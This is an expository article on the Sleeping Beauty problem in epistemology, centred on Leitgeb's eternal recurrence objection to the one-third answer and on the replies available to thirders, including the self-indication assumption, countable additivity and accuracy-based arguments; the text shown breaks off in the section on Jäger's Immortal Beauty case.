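# Leitgeb's Eternal Recurrence Objection to the One-Third Answer in Sleeping Beauty

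## The Sleeping Beauty problem and its three main answers

The Sleeping Beauty problem is a puzzle about how confident a person should be in the result of a coin toss when she does not know what day it is. It is a problem in epistemology, the study of knowledge and rational belief. Adam Elga's *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000) brought it to wide attention. Robert Stalnaker had already named the puzzle after learning of similar cases from Arnold Zuboff, and game theorists had discussed closely related problems. In *The Sleeping Beauty Controversy* (2017), the mathematician Peter Winkler estimated that there were about a hundred articles on it. Three answers dominate this literature, and Hannes Leitgeb attacked the most popular one in 2010 by applying the problem to cosmology.

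### The set-up

Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday. Between the two wakings, they give her a drug that erases her memory of the first. The wakings feel exactly alike. Beauty knows all this in advance. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

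The problem does not require such a drug to exist because, as Elga points out, Beauty only has to believe the researchers' description of the set-up.

Philosophers put the question in terms of credence, which is a degree of belief measured from 0 (certainty that something is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). On Sunday Beauty's credence in heads should plainly be 1/2. The difficulty starts when she wakes, because she is then unsure about two different sorts of thing. She does not know how the coin landed, and she does not know whether it is Monday or Tuesday. She could be in any of three situations:

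- heads-Monday: the coin landed heads and it is Monday;
- tails-Monday: the coin landed tails and it is Monday;
- tails-Tuesday: the coin landed tails and it is Tuesday.

Each of these is a centre, which is a position in a possible world picked out by a person and a time. Given her evidence, Beauty might occupy any of the three. They lie in only two possible worlds, one for each result of the toss, because tails-Monday and tails-Tuesday belong to the same world. Someone who knew every fact about that world, including that the coin landed tails and that Beauty woke twice, would still not know which of the two wakings was the present one.

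"The coin landed heads" is an uncentred proposition, a claim about what the world is like, whereas "Today is Monday" is a self-locating proposition, a claim about who, where or when one is in the world. David Builes gives a test for the difference in *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief*. Two people in the same world who share an uncentred belief are either both right or both wrong, but if they share the belief that it is Monday, one can be right and the other wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) compares self-locating uncertainty to having a complete and correct map without knowing where to put the "you are here" arrow. Beauty is asked about the coin, which is an uncentred question, and philosophers disagree about whether her uncertainty about what day it is should change her answer.

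### Elga's two arguments for one third

Elga answers 1/3, and people who agree with him are called thirders. Most published positions are thirder, according to Lennart Ackermans's *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (2026).

The first argument is based on long-run frequency. If the researchers ran the experiment 100 times, they would get about 50 heads, with one waking each, and about 50 tails, with two wakings each. About 50 of the roughly 150 wakings would follow heads, so on any particular waking Beauty should have credence 1/3 that it follows heads. Elga holds that the same reasoning applies when the researchers run the experiment only once.

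Halfers, who answer 1/2, reply that one should count tosses, not wakings. Martin Barlow (2025) observes in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* that if the experiment took place every week, the coin would land heads in half of the weeks, and a third of the wakings would fall in those weeks. Both sides accept this arithmetic, but it is harder to show which proportion should determine Beauty's credence on a single waking.

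Elga's second argument does without frequencies. It has two steps, each of which shows that two of the three centres deserve equal credence.

Suppose first that Beauty wakes and then learns that the coin landed tails. She knows that she is in either tails-Monday or tails-Tuesday. These lie in the same world and feel exactly the same, so she has no reason to favour either. Her credences in them should be equal, and they should already have been equal before she learned the result.

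This step rests on the restricted indifference principle, which Elga later stated exactly and defended in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. Two centres deserve equal credence if they belong to the same possible world and the people who occupy them cannot tell them apart from the inside. This holds whether the centres are occupied by one person at two times or by two different people. In the case that gives the article its title, Dr. Evil learns that someone has made a duplicate of him with the same apparent memories and present experiences. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should be as confident that he is the duplicate as that he is the original.

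Without the restriction to a single world, the principle would require a person to give equal credence to being where she seems to be and to being a brain in a vat with the same experiences in a quite different world. Elga rejects that stronger claim as absurd. The restriction also means that the principle does not apply to the comparison between heads-Monday and tails-Monday, since the coin lands differently in the two.

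Elga supports the principle with a thought experiment. Researchers duplicate a man called Al during the night and, independently, toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads. When Al wakes, his credence in heads should be 10%, and it should stay at 10% if he learns that he is Al. The disputed premise is that it should also be 10% if he learns "either the coin landed heads and I am Al, or it landed tails and I am the duplicate". To support this, Elga describes a variant in which the researchers let only Al wake if the coin lands heads and only the duplicate wake if it lands tails. Whoever wakes then has that same information, and Elga argues that it gives him no reason to revise his credence in heads. If "heads and I am Al" has 10% of the combined credence whether it is paired with "tails and I am Al" or with "tails and I am the duplicate", the two tails possibilities must have equal credence.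 A little more algebra shows that the two heads possibilities must also have equal credence.

The second step compares the two Monday centres. The researchers always wake Beauty on Monday, so they have no need to toss the coin before Monday night. Elga argues that her credence should not depend on when they toss it, and so we may suppose that they wait. If Beauty now learns that it is Monday, she is thinking about a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet, and her credence in heads should be 1/2. Among the Monday centres, then, heads has half of the credence:

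P(heads-Monday) / [P(heads-Monday) + P(tails-Monday)] = 1/2

It follows that Beauty's credences in heads-Monday and tails-Monday are equal. The first step showed that her credences in tails-Monday and tails-Tuesday are equal. The three credences must sum to 1, so each is 1/3. Since heads-Monday is the only centre in which the coin landed heads, her credence in heads is also 1/3. It returns to 1/2 if she learns that it is Monday.

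On the one-third answer, Beauty's credence in heads falls from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on Monday, although she was always certain that she would wake. Elga accepts that she learns nothing new about what the world is like, but he thinks her own position in time has become relevant to whether the coin landed heads. On waking she has credence 2/3 that it is Monday, in which case heads has a probability of 1/2, and credence 1/3 that it is Tuesday, in which case heads is impossible. The weighted average is 1/3. Elga also accepts that Beauty's change in credence is a counterexample to Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, according to which someone who is certain what she will believe tomorrow, and who expects neither new information nor any mental mishap before then, should believe it today. Other thirders, including Cian Dorr and Terry Horgan, think Beauty does learn something. According to Winkler,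 they hold that being awake when one might have been asleep can itself be evidence.

### Lewis's reply

David Lewis, whose earlier work had supplied the framework of centred worlds, answered Elga in 2001. He assumed that only new and relevant evidence should change a credence. On Sunday Beauty has credence 1/2 in heads. She knows that she will wake whatever happens, so she learns nothing relevant to the coin when she wakes, and her credence should stay at 1/2. Lewis agreed with Elga that the two tails centres deserve equal credence, so he assigned 1/4 each to tails-Monday and tails-Tuesday.

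Now Beauty learns that it is Monday. The standard way to update on new evidence is conditionalisation, which means setting to zero the credence of every possibility the evidence rules out, then scaling up the others in proportion until they sum to 1. Here the evidence rules out tails-Tuesday, leaving 1/2 for heads-Monday and 1/4 for tails-Monday. Rescaling turns these into 2/3 and 1/3, so Beauty's credence in heads rises to 2/3.

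A Lewisian halfer holds that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 on waking and 2/3 once she learns that it is Monday. Critics find the second number hard to accept. Lewis agreed with Elga that the researchers could put off the toss until Monday night, so Beauty ends up two-thirds confident that a fair coin that has not yet been tossed will land heads. Lewis's defence was that she has received unusual evidence about the future, namely that she is not in it. He held that credences should ordinarily match known chances, but he allowed exceptions for people with special information about how things will turn out, and he counted "it is Monday" as such information.

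Nick Bostrom (2006), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, found this hard to reconcile with the first half of Lewis's argument. If Beauty can gain evidence about the coin toss by learning that she is not yet in the future, it is unclear why she cannot also gain it by learning that she is now in the experiment and no longer in the preceding Sunday.

Ackermans makes a related argument about dreams. Suppose that early on both days, however the coin lands, Beauty dreams and knows that she is dreaming. By Lewis's reasoning she has still learned nothing relevant to the coin, so in the dream her credence in heads is 1/2. But she must now give some of that credence to a fourth centre, heads-Tuesday, because for all she knows it is Tuesday and the researchers are going to let her sleep on. When the researchers wake her, she can rule out heads-Tuesday, and conditionalising takes her credence in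 heads below 1/2. If she gave the four centres equal credence in the dream, it falls to exactly 1/3. A Lewisian can reply that this is a different problem, since the original Beauty does not dream, or does not reason properly when she does. Ackermans thinks this reply has a serious drawback, because it exempts a thinker from the norms of rationality merely for being asleep.

### The double halfer's answer

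For some years the debate went on as if these two positions were the only ones. Elga assumed that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 after she learns that it is Monday, and inferred that it should be 1/3 on waking. Lewis assumed that it should be 1/2 on waking, and inferred that it should rise to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday. The positions seemed to be the only options because both relied on conditionalisation, which makes the two premises incompatible. If Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2 on waking and she gives any credence to tails-Tuesday, then ruling out tails-Tuesday must raise her credence in heads above 1/2.

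Double halfers keep both premises and reject the rule that makes them conflict. They answer 1/2 both when Beauty wakes and after she learns that it is Monday. In *Sleeping Beauty and the Dynamics of De Se Beliefs*, Christopher Meacham (2008) developed a replacement for the rule, which he calls compartmentalised conditionalisation. Beauty first sets her credences in whole worlds, changing them only when her evidence rules out a world. She then divides each world's credence among its remaining centres. Learning that it is Monday removes a centre from the tails world but does not rule out that world. Tails therefore keeps its credence of 1/2, all of which now goes to tails-Monday.

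The Halfer Rule generalises this idea. As Builes states it, one conditionalises one's prior credences only on the strongest uncentred proposition that follows from one's evidence. If Beauty's evidence is "I am awake and it is Monday", that proposition is that she wakes on Monday. This happens however the coin lands, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2. "I am awake and it is Tuesday" implies that she wakes on Tuesday, which happens only on tails, so her credence in heads drops to 0. Halfers do not all agree on how to extend their answer to other cases. In *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, Vincent Conitzer (2015) notes that they generally lack a full account of this, and that the Halfer Rule is a notable exception.

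Breaking with conditionalisation may not be a serious fault, because the rule already has trouble with beliefs about the time. It makes certainties permanent, so that, as Meacham notes, someone who looked at a reliable clock at 9:00 would still have to be certain at 9:01 that it was 9:00. Most people who work on such beliefs accept that the rule needs some amendment, though not necessarily this one. Bostrom, who also defends 1/2 at both points, denies that his answer violates the rule. Before anyone tells Beauty the day, part of her evidence is that nobody has told her. When she is told, she loses that piece of evidence as well as gaining another, and plain conditionalisation covers only gains.

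Michael Titelbaum has raised a different difficulty for double halfers, which Builes discusses. Suppose the researchers toss the original coin on Monday and a second fair coin on Tuesday, and nothing depends on the second toss. When Beauty wakes, she gives credence 1/2 to heads-Monday, in which today's coin lands heads. On an even split, she gives 1/4 to tails-Monday, in which it lands tails, and 1/4 to tails-Tuesday, in which it has a 1/2 chance of landing heads. Her credence that today's coin will land heads is therefore 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8, even though the coin is fair and she has no special information about it. Builes grants that this is a strong objection to anyone who became a double halfer to keep credences in line with known chances.

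The three views give Beauty the following credences in heads:

| View | On waking | After learning that it is Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewisian halfer | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 1/2 |

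## Leitgeb's argument from a universe that may repeat forever

A thirder's credence in heads depends on how often Beauty wakes if the coin lands tails. With two tails wakings it is 1/3, and with more, Elga's reasoning seems to lower it. Leitgeb (2010), in *Sleeping Beauty and Eternal Recurrence*, extended this reasoning to a cosmological case in which the number of wakings is infinite.

### The two models

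As Builes restates the case, astrophysicists have narrowed the possible histories of our universe to two models. On the one-history model, the universe expands forever and everything in it happens once. On the recurrence model, it expands and contracts without end, and each cycle repeats the same history. An indeterministic quantum event shortly after the Big Bang settled which model is true, and each had a chance of 1/2. How confident should someone who knows all this be that history repeats?

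The quantum event corresponds to the coin toss, the one-history model to heads and the recurrence model to tails. On the one-history model, a person has only one centre she might occupy, assuming the universe contains no exact duplicates of her. On the recurrence model, there is one in every cycle, and she cannot tell from anything she sees or remembers which cycle she is in. The case needs no memory drug because nobody remembers an earlier cycle.

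Leitgeb argues that thirders must be certain that history repeats, although the obvious credence is 1/2, the chance of recurrence. The same holds for any smaller chance above zero. The argument also seems to work without objective chances, since a thirder who gives recurrence any credence above zero, before considering how many centres each model contains, should end up certain of it. In 2020, Builes knew of only one thirder, Alastair Wilson, who had argued that objective chances make a crucial difference in such cases.

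### A finite number of cycles

The source of this certainty is easier to see if the recurrence model has a fixed number of cycles, n. Let p be the prior credence in recurrence. Both steps of Elga's argument still apply.

The restricted indifference principle covers the n cycles, since they belong to one world and the person cannot tell them apart. Each cycle therefore gets the same credence. Now suppose she learns that she is in the first cycle, counting the single history of the one-history model as a first cycle too. This is like Beauty's learning that it is Monday, and it leaves one centre for each model. A thirder holds that her credence in recurrence should then be p. So even before she learns this, her credence in "history repeats and this is the first cycle" must stand to her credence in the one-history model as p to 1 − p. All n cycles together stand to it as np to 1 − p. The credences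 must sum to 1, which gives:

credence in recurrence = np / (np + 1 − p)

The thirder multiplies the prior odds on recurrence by the number of cycles, n. If the prior probability of recurrence, p, is 1/2 and n = 2, this is the original problem, and the thirder gives recurrence a probability of 2/3, the same as tails.

| Prior credence in recurrence | Number of cycles | Thirder's final credence in recurrence |
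|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 1/2 | 10 | 10/11 (about 0.91) |
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 1000/1001 (about 0.999) |
| one in a million | one billion | about 0.999 |

In the last row, the odds start at about a million to one against recurrence, and a billion cycles change them to about a thousand to one in favour. However small p is, enough cycles bring the final credence as close to 1 as one likes.

The step about the first cycle has less support here than in Elga's case. Elga could postpone the toss until after Beauty's Monday waking, but Leitgeb's quantum event was over long before anyone existed. A thirder who agrees with Elga that timing is irrelevant can instead imagine that the event happens at the end of the first expansion and determines whether the universe contracts.

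If there are no chances, there is no event to postpone, and p must come from something else, perhaps the relative simplicity of the two models. Meacham argues that Elga's reasoning does not depend on chance, because it works for any two hypotheses that Beauty has some reason to believe equally on Sunday. But on Sunday Beauty knows where she is and has a definite credence in each hypothesis, and it is possible that nobody in Leitgeb's universe has ever been in that position.

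Builes also adapts Elga's frequency argument. If there are many universes, each with a 1/2 chance of recurring, about half of them will recur. Each recurring universe contains infinitely many people in the same situation, and each of the others contains only one, so almost everyone in that situation lives in a recurring universe. If credence in recurrence should match that proportion, it should be 1. A halfer can reply that only half of the universes recur, which raises the old dispute about whether to count wakings or tosses. The argument works best for a large but finite collection of universes. If there were infinitely many, there would be infinitely many people in recurring universes and infinitely many in non-recurring ones, and the proportion would depend on the order in which one counted them.

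### Infinitely many cycles

The finite results approach 1 without reaching it, and what is true of every finite number need not be true of infinity, but the infinite case can also be argued directly. If infinitely many cycles each had the same credence above 0, some finite number of them would have a total credence above 1, which is impossible. (At 1/1000 each, 1,001 cycles would be enough.) Each cycle must therefore have credence 0. The credence of the one-history model is a fixed multiple of the first cycle's, so it is also 0, which leaves a credence of 1 for recurrence.

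But the fixed ratio came from a conditional credence, her credence in recurrence given that she is in the first cycle. On the usual definition, a conditional credence is one credence divided by another, and here both are 0. In *Sleeping Beauty’s Evidence*, Russell (2020) restricts a principle for combining pieces of evidence in the standard way, to cases where the evidence one conditions on has nonzero probability.

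A more careful version avoids the illegitimate division. Suppose Beauty has some credence x above 0 in the one-history model. Then her credence that this is the first cycle is also x, since the first cycle of a recurring universe contributes zero credence. Given that this is the first cycle, her credence in the one-history model is x/x, or 1. But the thirder says it should be 1 − p, so x cannot be above 0.

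This rules out every positive credence in the one-history model, but it does not show that credence 0 is satisfactory. At 0 the conditional credence is undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing by 0, and a thirder who insists that it must equal 1 − p could conclude that no assignment of credences is right. To reach Leitgeb's conclusion, one has to either drop the requirement in this case or treat conditional credences as basic, as some theories of probability do.

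### Countable additivity

If two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true should be the sum of the credences in each. Easwaran writes in *Why Countable Additivity?* that all theorists accept this rule for any finite number of incompatible propositions. Countable additivity extends it to infinite collections whose members can be numbered first, second, third and so on. The extension is controversial, although much of the standard mathematics of probability depends on it.

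The cycles form such a list. The thirder gives credence 0 to being in any particular cycle and credence 1 to being in some cycle. These credences violate countable additivity, because the zeros add up to 0 rather than 1.

The same conflict arises whenever someone spreads credence evenly over an infinite list. The MIT lecture notes *Countable Additivity* use the example of God choosing a positive integer. If every integer has credence 0, the total is 0, and if every integer has the same credence above 0, the total is infinite. Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the subjective theory of probability, rejected countable additivity because he thought it wrong to forbid an even distribution over an infinite lottery, as Howson (2024) explains in *Beyond finite additivity*.

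Halfers have this problem too. Suppose a halfer gives recurrence a credence of 1/2 and divides it evenly among the cycles, as Lewis divided his credence in tails between Monday and Tuesday. Each cycle again gets 0, and the zeros do not add up to 1/2. Anyone who combined even division with countable additivity would have to give recurrence credence 0 and be certain that history does not repeat.

Jacob Ross argued in 2010 that countable additivity is a special problem for thirders, but he used a different case from Leitgeb's. He first stated a general rule, the Generalised Thirder Principle. As Weatherson quotes it in *Ross on Sleeping Beauty* (2013), Beauty's credence in a hypothesis should be proportional to its objective chance multiplied by the number of times she wakes if it is true. The formula for n cycles applies the same rule to cosmology, with a prior credence in place of the objective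 chance.

*To sleep, perchance to have indiscriminable collocated awakenings*, a reply to Ross, describes an example he calls Sleeping Beauty in St. Petersburg. A random process selects the number 1 with chance 1/2, 2 with chance 1/4, 3 with chance 1/8, and so on. Beauty wakes twice if the number is 1, four times if it is 2, eight times if it is 3, and so on. Multiplying each number's chance by its number of wakings always gives 1, so a thirder must have equal credence in infinitely many numbers. A halfer can keep credences equal to the chances, which sum to 1.

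Ross responds to the suggestion that almost everyone, halfers included, already violates countable additivity by accepting an indifference principle. He replies that halfers violate it only for self-locating propositions, whereas the question of which number came up is uncentred. By that standard, Leitgeb's case does not count against thirders in particular. Their credences in the two models are 0 and 1, which sum to 1 as they should. They violate countable additivity only in their credences about which cycle this is, and so do halfers who divide credence evenly.

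Ross also limits his own indifference principle to hypotheses on which Beauty wakes a finite number of times. A thirder who accepts only this limited principle can resist the infinite argument. With p = 1/2, she could give 1/3 to the one-history model, 1/3 to the first cycle, 1/6 to the second, and half as much to each later cycle as to the one before. Her credences in the cycles then add up to 2/3, and countable additivity holds. Meacham mentions shrinking credences like these as a possible way to avoid a related argument. The result here is odd, because her credence in recurrence would be 1000/1001 if recurrence meant 1,000 cycles but only 2/3 if it meant infinitely many.

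Some of Ross's critics think the conflict matters less than he supposes. *To sleep, perchance to have indiscriminable collocated awakenings* points out that the conflict arises only when the expected number of wakings is infinite, which could not happen in any world where people face a reasonably steady risk of death. This objection is weaker against Leitgeb, because the people in his case are mortal and the question at issue is whether the universe goes on forever.

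The same paper defends countable additivity with a betting argument. Suppose someone's credences that an unknown number is 1, 2, 3 and so on add up to 1 − ε, for some positive ε. For any bound, her credence that the number is above it is at least ε. She will therefore pay a dollar for a bet that returns 2/ε dollars if the next number in a series is the largest so far. Now take M such numbers. For each possible order, one person with these credences hears the numbers in that order and bets on every one, and all these people share one account. They need to win a fraction ε/2 of their bets to break even. But the largest number beats all those before it in every order, the second largest in only half of the orders, the third largest in a third, and so on. The fraction of bets won is at most about (log M)/M, which shrinks towards 0 as M grows, so the group is sure to lose if the series is long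 enough. The argument therefore depends on counting the group's loss against each person's credences. There is a standard argument that no betting argument for countable additivity can be valid, but Lopez-Wild finds it too quick in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*.

Russell thinks that the puzzle is at fault. By convention, readers fill in the details of a probability puzzle by assuming that the probabilities are coherent and uniform over the cases described. These assumptions conflict when there are infinitely many days, so Russell concludes that the story leaves the probabilities unclear. The same would apply to infinitely many cycles, but not to a billion.

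### The premises and the charge of absurdity

The problems about infinity affect only the step from near-certainty to certainty. For a long finite series, the argument needs four premises:

- The person's prior credence in recurrence is neither 0 nor 1.
- She has one indistinguishable centre in each cycle of the recurrence model and only one centre in the one-history model.
- She should divide her credence in recurrence equally among the cycles.
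- If she learned that she was in the first cycle, her credence in recurrence should equal her prior credence.

The formula follows from these by algebra. A thirder could reject the first premise by giving zero credence to worlds that multiply her centres. Meacham objects that a scientist who built a machine to duplicate her own mental state would then have to be certain that it had failed, even if she had every reason to think that it worked.

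One can also answer 1/3 in the original problem without accepting the premise about equal division. Weatherson defends 1/3 by comparing the heads waking with the first tails waking and with the last one. These comparisons fix all of Beauty's credences if there are two tails wakings, but if there are three, they leave her credence in the middle one open. She could then give 1/5 to heads and 1/5, 2/5 and 1/5 to the three tails wakings, whereas the Generalised Thirder Principle gives 1/4 to each of the four wakings. In *All roads lead to violations of countable additivity*, Ross objected to an earlier version of this defence. Weatherson accepts that the original argument failed and offers replacements.

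For a universe with 1,000 cycles and a prior of 1/2, Weatherson's comparisons would require a credence of at least 2/3 in recurrence, because the first and last cycles must each get as much credence as the one-history model. They would not require a credence of 1000/1001. Thirders who rely, as Elga does, on the restricted indifference principle cannot use this defence, because that principle requires equal credence in all the tails wakings, however many there are.

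Someone could accept the whole derivation but deny that its conclusion is absurd. Builes treats the conclusion as plainly implausible. That is understandable, because the person knows that the chance was 1/2 and has observed nothing that favours either model, yet she becomes certain of one of them. Conditionalising never lowers a credence of 1, so no observation she thought possible could later change her mind. People react similarly to Nick Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher, who settles a question in cosmology by counting observers, and to the conclusion in *Immortal Beauty* (Jäger 2021) that a thirder can have surprisingly strong evidence for her own reincarnation.

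Meacham's Many Brains argument, which he credits to Tim Maudlin, leads to the more disturbing conclusion that a thirder should become nearly certain that she is a brain in a vat. Suppose she gives some small credence to the hypothesis that brains in vats are constantly coming into existence in states that feel exactly like her own, and gives the rest to there being no such duplicates. As the supposed number of brains grows, her credence in the hypothesis should rise towards 1. By the restricted indifference principle, she must divide that credence evenly between being the person she takes herself to be and being each of the brains. When there are many brains, nearly all of her credence therefore goes to being one of them.

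The number of brains is finite at every moment, so this argument avoids both the division by zero and the conflict with countable additivity. Its conclusion is also harder to accept than Leitgeb's. Someone who believes that history repeats can keep her ordinary beliefs about her life, since they are true in every cycle, whereas a brain in a vat is wrong about almost everything around it. Meacham's case for rejecting the conclusion is modest. He gives some credence to worlds that multiply his centres, but he does not believe what the argument implies he should, and he does not feel particularly irrational.

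## How thirders can answer

A thirder can accept the conclusion of Leitgeb's argument or look for a difference between his case and Beauty's that justifies a different answer. Builes, who discusses Leitgeb by name, suggests that the cases differ because both of Beauty's tails wakings belong to one person, whereas the people in different cycles may be different people. Alastair Wilson proposed another difference, the role of objective chance, in a debate about quantum mechanics. Much of the other relevant work is about different cases, and Jäger does not cite Leitgeb.

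### Accepting the conclusion

A thirder who accepts the conclusion can appeal to a general rule that Nick Bostrom calls the self-indication assumption. Other things being equal, your existence is a reason to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist. Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2022), in *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, state the rule as a procedure. Each centre gets the prior probability of its world, the centres that your evidence rules out are set to zero, and the rest are rescaled to sum to 1. The probability of each world is then proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the number of centres in it that fit your evidence. For Beauty, this gives heads a probability of 1/3, and for a universe with n cycles it gives the thirder's formula, np / (np + 1 − p).

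Isaacs and colleagues do not endorse the rule, but they see some sense in it, because one might think that the more people there are, the more likely it is that you are one of them. They dislike some of its consequences but do not consider this decisive, and they note that every precise rule they know of faces serious objections.

*Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures* (Dorr and Arntzenius 2016) discusses a case of Bostrom's in which the rule also has an advantage. A machine creates one person in cell 1 of a dungeon and then flips a fair coin. On tails it stops, and on heads it creates 99 more people, in cells 2 to 100. You are in one of the cells and then discover that it is cell 1. Under the self-indication assumption, your credence in heads starts at 100/101 and falls to 1/2. If you instead start at 1/2 and treat yourself as equally likely to be anyone the machine created, your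 credence falls to 1/101, even though the machine flipped a fair coin after creating you.

The best-known objection to the self-indication assumption is Bostrom's story of the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have narrowed the search for a final theory to two candidates. Both imply that the universe is finite, but one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. The physicists are preparing an experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the self-indication assumption already makes the theory with more observers about a trillion times more likely to be true.

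Dorr and Arntzenius give a version about our actual situation. Nobody knows how easily intelligent life evolves. If the universe is finite but very large, different answers imply very different numbers of observers, so a preference for large populations should make us confident now that life evolves easily. Even given that we have met no aliens, we should expect the average galaxy to contain many inhabited solar systems. Dorr and Arntzenius find this absurd. They accept that abundant life is a reasonable hypothesis, but think it is unreasonable to be nearly sure of it given how little we know.

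They also question the idea that existing is evidence for a large population. For the rule to work this way in every version of the dungeon case, the probability that you exist would have to grow in proportion to the number of people, but a probability cannot exceed 1. They think it would be better to build the preference for large populations into one's prior credences. But those priors would no longer match the known chances, and someone in Leitgeb's universe would have to favour recurrence before considering any evidence.

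Thirders can therefore consistently accept the conclusion for a long finite series of cycles, but doing so commits them to much more than a belief about Leitgeb's imaginary universe. The infinite case needs further argument, because Isaacs and colleagues state the rule for worlds with finitely many centres, and multiplying a probability by infinity gives a result that one cannot rescale into a probability.

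### Comparing shares instead of numbers

A thirder about Beauty does not have to accept the self-indication assumption. Dorr has defended 1/3 but rejects the preference for large populations. The principle that Dorr and Arntzenius favour for finite worlds gives different answers in the two cases. Under this principle, your prior probability of being in a certain situation, given a hypothesis, should equal the share of all observers' time that people would spend in that situation if the hypothesis were true.

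Suppose that on heads, Beauty's single waking takes up a billionth of all the time observers ever live through. On tails, her two wakings take up about two billionths. Her evidence is therefore about twice as likely on tails, and her credence in heads should be very close to 1/3. If she then learns that it is Monday, her credence should return to about 1/2.

In Leitgeb's case, let f be the share of all observers' time spent in your present situation if history happens once. If history happens n times, the time spent in your situation and the total time are both n times as long, so the share is still f. Your evidence is therefore equally likely on both models, and your credence in recurrence should stay at p.

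This looks like what the thirder needs, but it means giving up the premise about the first cycle. If you learned that you were in the first cycle, your evidence would take up a share of f on the one-history model and only f/n on the recurrence model. With 1,000 cycles and a prior of 1/2, your credence in recurrence would fall to 1/1001. If the quantum event were still to come, at the end of the first expansion, you would be almost certain how it would turn out. Dorr and Arntzenius accept the corresponding result in the dungeon, where a person who knows that she is in cell 1 should be confident that she is alone. A thirder who finds Lewis's 2/3 hard to believe may find this at least as hard to believe.

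The 1/3 answer also depends on Beauty's wakings being a tiny part of all the experience in the world. If they were all of it, they would take up all of observers' time however the coin landed, and the principle would give 1/2.

The principle covers only finite populations. For some simple infinite arrangements, Dorr and Arntzenius take the limit of the share as the region grows. This method seems well suited to an exactly repeating history, since the share is f after any whole number of cycles. When several simple methods give different answers, they recommend a weighted average of them.

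### One person or many

Builes's suggestion for thirders starts from a calculation about accuracy. Following Brian Kierland and Bradley Monton, he measures the inaccuracy of a credence by the square of its distance from the truth, counting a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0. If Beauty's credence in heads is h, her inaccuracy at each waking is (1 − h)² if the coin landed heads and h² if it landed tails. On tails she is inaccurate twice, and she can either add the two amounts or average them:

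- expected total inaccuracy: ½(1 − h)² + ½(h² + h²), which is lowest when h = 1/3;
- expected average inaccuracy: ½(1 − h)² + ½h², which is lowest when h = 1/2.

Both methods give 1/2 once she knows that it is Monday, so the first makes her a thirder and the second a double halfer. Builes agrees with several earlier writers that accuracy alone does not determine which method to use.

He then changes the case to Duplicating Beauty, in which Beauty wakes on Monday whatever happens and the researchers toss the coin that night. On tails, they create a perfect duplicate of her, who wakes on Tuesday. When Beauty wakes, she does not know whether she is the original or the duplicate, but she knows that only one waking is hers, however the coin lands. If she wants to minimise her own total inaccuracy, she has only one waking's inaccuracy to count, so both methods give 1/2.

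The same calculation can be applied to Leitgeb's case. Let r be a person's credence in recurrence. If each cycle contains a different person, her own expected total inaccuracy is (1 − p)r² + p(1 − r)², which is lowest when r = p. If she herself lives in all n cycles, the second term is n times as large, and the thirder's formula again gives the lowest point. With p = 1/2, the credences in heads, or in the one-history model, are as follows:

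| Case | Minimising one's own total inaccuracy | Minimising average inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sleeping Beauty | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Duplicating Beauty | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| n cycles, a different person in each | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| n cycles, the same person in all | 1/(n + 1) | 1/2 |

A thirder can answer 1/3 in Beauty's case and 1/2 in Leitgeb's by holding that the people in other cycles are different people from those in this one. Builes thinks the same move would answer Meacham's Many Brains argument.

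This answer requires the thirder to give up Elga's argument for 1/3, because both steps of the argument work equally well with a duplicate and so also give 1/3 in Duplicating Beauty.

Builes raises a different objection. Suppose that on tails a neurosurgeon replaces some percentage of Beauty's body with exact copies of its parts before she wakes on Tuesday. At 0% this is the original problem, and at 100% the person who wakes is presumably a duplicate. At 50%, Beauty might have credence 1/2 that the person who would wake on Tuesday is herself. Builes averages 1/3, the answer if it would be her, and 1/2, the answer if it would not, to get 5/12. If she then reads some philosophy and her credence that it would be her drops to 1/4, her credence in heads should rise to 11/24. (Builes gives 3/8, which comes from swapping the weights.) The objection is that reading about personal identity should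 not change her credence in how a fair coin landed.

The number 5/12 is open to question. If Beauty minimises her expected total inaccuracy directly, counting the Tuesday waking as hers with probability 1/2, the answer is 2/5. The objection is equally strong with either number, but the choice of method matters greatly in Leitgeb's case.

On some theories of personal identity, a person's counterpart in the next cycle is that same person. Jäger cites Michael Huemer's example of theories that identify people by qualities such as personality and upbringing. Suppose a thirder gives 1% credence to such a theory, and recurrence means a billion cycles. If history repeats, the expected number of lives that are hers is about ten million. With a prior of 1/2 in recurrence, she minimises her expected total inaccuracy by having a credence in recurrence of about 0.9999999. If the number of cycles is infinite,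 any credence above zero in such a theory again leads to certainty that history repeats, because her expected total inaccuracy is infinite unless her credence in recurrence is 1.

Averaging the two answers, as Builes does, would keep her credence near 0.505. But then she would no longer be minimising her expected total inaccuracy, and that goal was her reason for treating personal identity as relevant. If she keeps the goal, the reply helps her only when she is completely certain that she does not live again in other cycles.

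### Immortal Beauty

Jäger examines what thirders should think if the later lives really are their own. In the Immortal Beauty case, God creates a universe with an infinite past and future and flips a coin. On heads, Beauty lives in exactly one century. On tails, she lives in infinitely many, with no first or last. God tells her all this except how the coin landed and which centuries were chosen. Jäger argues that if Beauty should answer 1/3 in the original problem, she should here have credence 0 in heads and be certain of her own reincarnation. The argument changes the original problem in five steps:

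1. On heads, the researchers wake Beauty either on Monday or on Tuesday, and she does not know which they have planned.
2. Beauty does not exist on Sunday. The researchers create her after the coin toss.
3. On tails, instead of erasing her memory, they kill her on Monday and reincarnate her on Tuesday in a duplicate body.
4. The experiment lasts longer, and on tails she has m lives. Her credence in heads should now be 1/(m + 1).
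5. The days become centuries, and m becomes infinite.

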